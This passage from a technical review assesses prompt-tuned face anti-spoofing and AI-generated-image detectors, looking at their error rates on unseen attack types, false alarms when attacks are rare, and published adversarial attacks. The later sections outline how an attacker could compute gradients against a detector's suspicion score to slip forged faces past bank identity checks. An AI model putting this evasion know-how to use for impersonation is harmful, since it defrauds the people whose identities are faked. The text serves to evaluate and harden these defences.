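They also turn some of the live training images into imitation attacks, using colour distortion to imitate prints, wavy interference patterns to imitate replayed screens, and geometric distortion to imitate face swaps. The table shows what each part contributes when the detector is tested on a type of attack missing from its real training data. The figures are average classification error rates, the mean of the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine faces flagged.

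| Version | Trained on digital, tested on physical | Trained on physical, tested on digital |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prompts nor imitation attacks | 18.44% | 18.66% |
| Chosen prompts only | 13.87% | 19.23% |
| Imitation attacks only | 0.45% | 7.63% |
| Imitation attacks, same prompts for every image | 0.39% | 10.07% |
| Imitation attacks, prompts chosen for each image | 0.45% | 0.81% |

Using the same prompts for every image made the detector worse on digital attacks than using no prompts, but choosing prompts for each image cut the error rate from 7.63% to 0.81%.

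Calling these attacks "unseen" is generous, because Gallin-Martel and colleagues knew which type was missing in each test and chose the imitations to fill the gap. They had no reliable way to imitate adversarial noise, so they left it out of the imitations. The 0.81% includes the results for adversarial noise, but there is no separate figure for them. If adversarial images made up much of the test, the detector must have caught most of them.

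Detection is much harder when the camera and surroundings change. In a second benchmark, Gallin-Martel and colleagues trained the detector on three sets of physical attacks and tested it on a fourth. The average error rate over the four combinations was 9.71%. Some detectors that also use text did better. The best had an error rate of 1.33%, but it has 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for the prompted detector.

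Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, keep CLIP's encoders fixed and learn separate prompts for physical and digital attacks. They argue that the two tasks pull a shared prompt in different directions. They used part of a dataset that covers 54 kinds of attack, 40 of them digital.

The average error rate was 28.09%, compared with 34.87% for CLIP without learned prompts. A detector that always gave the same answer would have an error rate of 50%. The prompted detector would be far too unreliable for a bank to use. The dataset is harder than UniAttackData, so the gap to DINO-VPT does not measure the accuracy lost by keeping the encoders fixed.

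The comparison with older prompts is also doubtful. CoOp, a standard way to learn text prompts, had an error rate of 71.29% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 21.97%. Both are far worse than guessing, so the detector usually ranked the images the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would give an error rate of 28.71%, almost the same as the new method's, and an AUC of 78.03%, better than the new method's 72.55%. CoOp may have learned to tell the images apart well, with the labels then swapped somewhere in the test.

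### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught, as with the detectors in the 2025 competition. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 attempts, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector correctly classifies 87.08% of both attacks and genuine attempts, as in the best-match case. It would catch about nine attacks (10 × 0.8708) and wrongly flag about 1,291 genuine attempts (9,990 × 0.1292).

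In general, if π is the share of attempts that are attacks, t the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of genuine users it flags, the probability that an alarm is correct is

π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

Here that is 0.67%, or about one alarm in 150. The next table repeats the calculation for the other detectors, assuming that each reported accuracy applies equally to attacks and genuine users.

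| Accuracy on both classes | Attacks caught, out of 10 | Genuine users flagged, out of 9,990 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.08% (generated faces, best match) | 8.7 | 1,291 | 0.7% |
| 91.96% (TrueFace) | 9.2 | 803 | 1.1% |
| 97.92% (generated faces, average match) | 9.8 | 208 | 4.5% |
| 99.37% (DINO-VPT, mean of the two unseen types) | 9.9 | 63 | 14% |
| 99.87% (CLIP with prompt and adapter) | 10.0 | 13 | 43% |

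Even the last detector would be wrong in more than half of its alarms, and the table understates how many false alarms it would raise. It probably flags about 2% of clean faces, which would mean 200 genuine users instead of 13.

The first row is uncertain too, because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. If half of the best-match test images were genuine, 87.08% accuracy could mean that the detector flagged no genuine faces and caught 74% of the fakes. The bank would then catch seven attacks with no false alarms. The same accuracy could also mean that the detector caught every fake but flagged 26% of the genuine faces, or 2,581 customers. Developers who want operators to use a detector should report both error rates, at a threshold chosen before the test.

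An operator can raise the alarm threshold so that the detector flags fewer genuine users. But for half of the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 87% of the attacks, it must flag no more than about one genuine user in 1,150, which is a demanding target.

The effect of an alarm depends on how the app handles the flagged image. If the app asks for another photograph, most customers lose a few seconds, but an attacker gets another attempt. Customers whose camera or skin tone triggers the alarm may fail every time. If an employee spends two minutes on each flagged image, 1,291 false alarms take 43 hours. The employee may also let the fakes through, because best-match pictures look much like the real customer.

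### Attacks on the detector

A detector is a neural network, so an attacker can compute a perturbation against it. Attackers have done this to synthetic-image detectors for years. *Black-Box Attack against GAN-Generated Image Detector with Contrastive Perturbation* (2022) trained a model to remove the traces GANs leave in pictures, using changes too faint to see. The model lowered the accuracy of several detectors on pictures from six GANs.

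Carlini and Farid showed earlier that an attacker can fool a detector without knowing its internals. As *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts, they built adversarial images against a surrogate model and used them on a hidden detector, whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

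Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three newer detectors that use diffusion models. One of them, DIRE, turns a picture into noise and then reconstructs it. A diffusion model usually reconstructs a synthetic picture more accurately than a real one, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. The process has many steps, and storing them all to compute a gradient would take too much memory, so Jiang and colleagues recomputed the steps backwards, which keeps memory use constant.

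For each of four image generators, the test used 5,000 real pictures from ImageNet and 5,000 synthetic ones. An attacker who knew the whole detector, using 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to nearly 0%. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52% when the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to make the training data.

In a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, but the score does not show which pictures were mislabelled. AEROBLADE, one of the three detectors, scored exactly 50.00% in every combination, which suggests that it gave all the pictures the same label. If that label was "real", it let every fake through, which would help an impersonator. If it was "synthetic", it caught every fake but also rejected every genuine picture, which would shut out honest users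 only if somebody altered their pictures too.

Adversarial training and diffusion purification gave little protection. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction errors so small that a faint perturbation overwhelms them. Their detectors use no prompts, and their images are not of faces. But *CLaRE* (2025), which detects generated faces, combines CLIP and prompt tuning with the same kind of reconstruction error, so it may be vulnerable too.

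#### What this means for prompted detectors

The evidence closest to prompted detectors comes from *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on seven detectors of synthetic images, several of them built on CLIP. The attacks used PGD with budgets of at least 16/255, large enough to be visible in smooth areas. Perturbations made for one CLIP-based detector also fooled the other CLIP-based ones at least 77.6% of the time. Perturbations made for two detectors of other kinds transferred at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time.

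Detectors that share a pretrained encoder therefore seem to share its weaknesses. If a developer builds a detector by adding a prompt to public CLIP, the attacker already has most of it. Keeping the prompt secret would help only if the attacker could not make a good substitute, and a substitute is easy to train. The noise detector's text prompt has 12,000 values and needed fewer than 10,000 pictures for training.

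Nor does the prompt make the gradient hard to compute. Once training ends, the two phrases in the noise detector become two fixed embeddings, a for "Adversarial" and c for "Clean". The suspicion score is then

d(x) = cos(f*(x), a) − cos(f*(x), c)

An attacker can follow the gradient of this score, as they would with a recogniser's similarity score, and combine both scores in one objective. DINO-VPT's discrete choice between prompts has no useful gradient, but BPDA can approximate one. The attacker could also try to make the routing network choose the prompt for live faces. Neither study reports an attack on its own detector.

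The difficulty of the combined attack depends on how the attacker fools the matcher. A generated face already matches the victim because of its visible features, so the attacker only has to add noise that hides the traces of the generator. This noise may hardly affect the match if the detector and the matcher respond to different details. With adversarial noise, the perturbation that fools the matcher is also the evidence used by the detector. The attacker has to find noise that fools the matcher without triggering the detector, which leaves fewer options within the same perturbation budget. A prompted detector may therefore be more robust to adversarial noise than to generated faces, but nobody appears to have tested this on a face recognition system.
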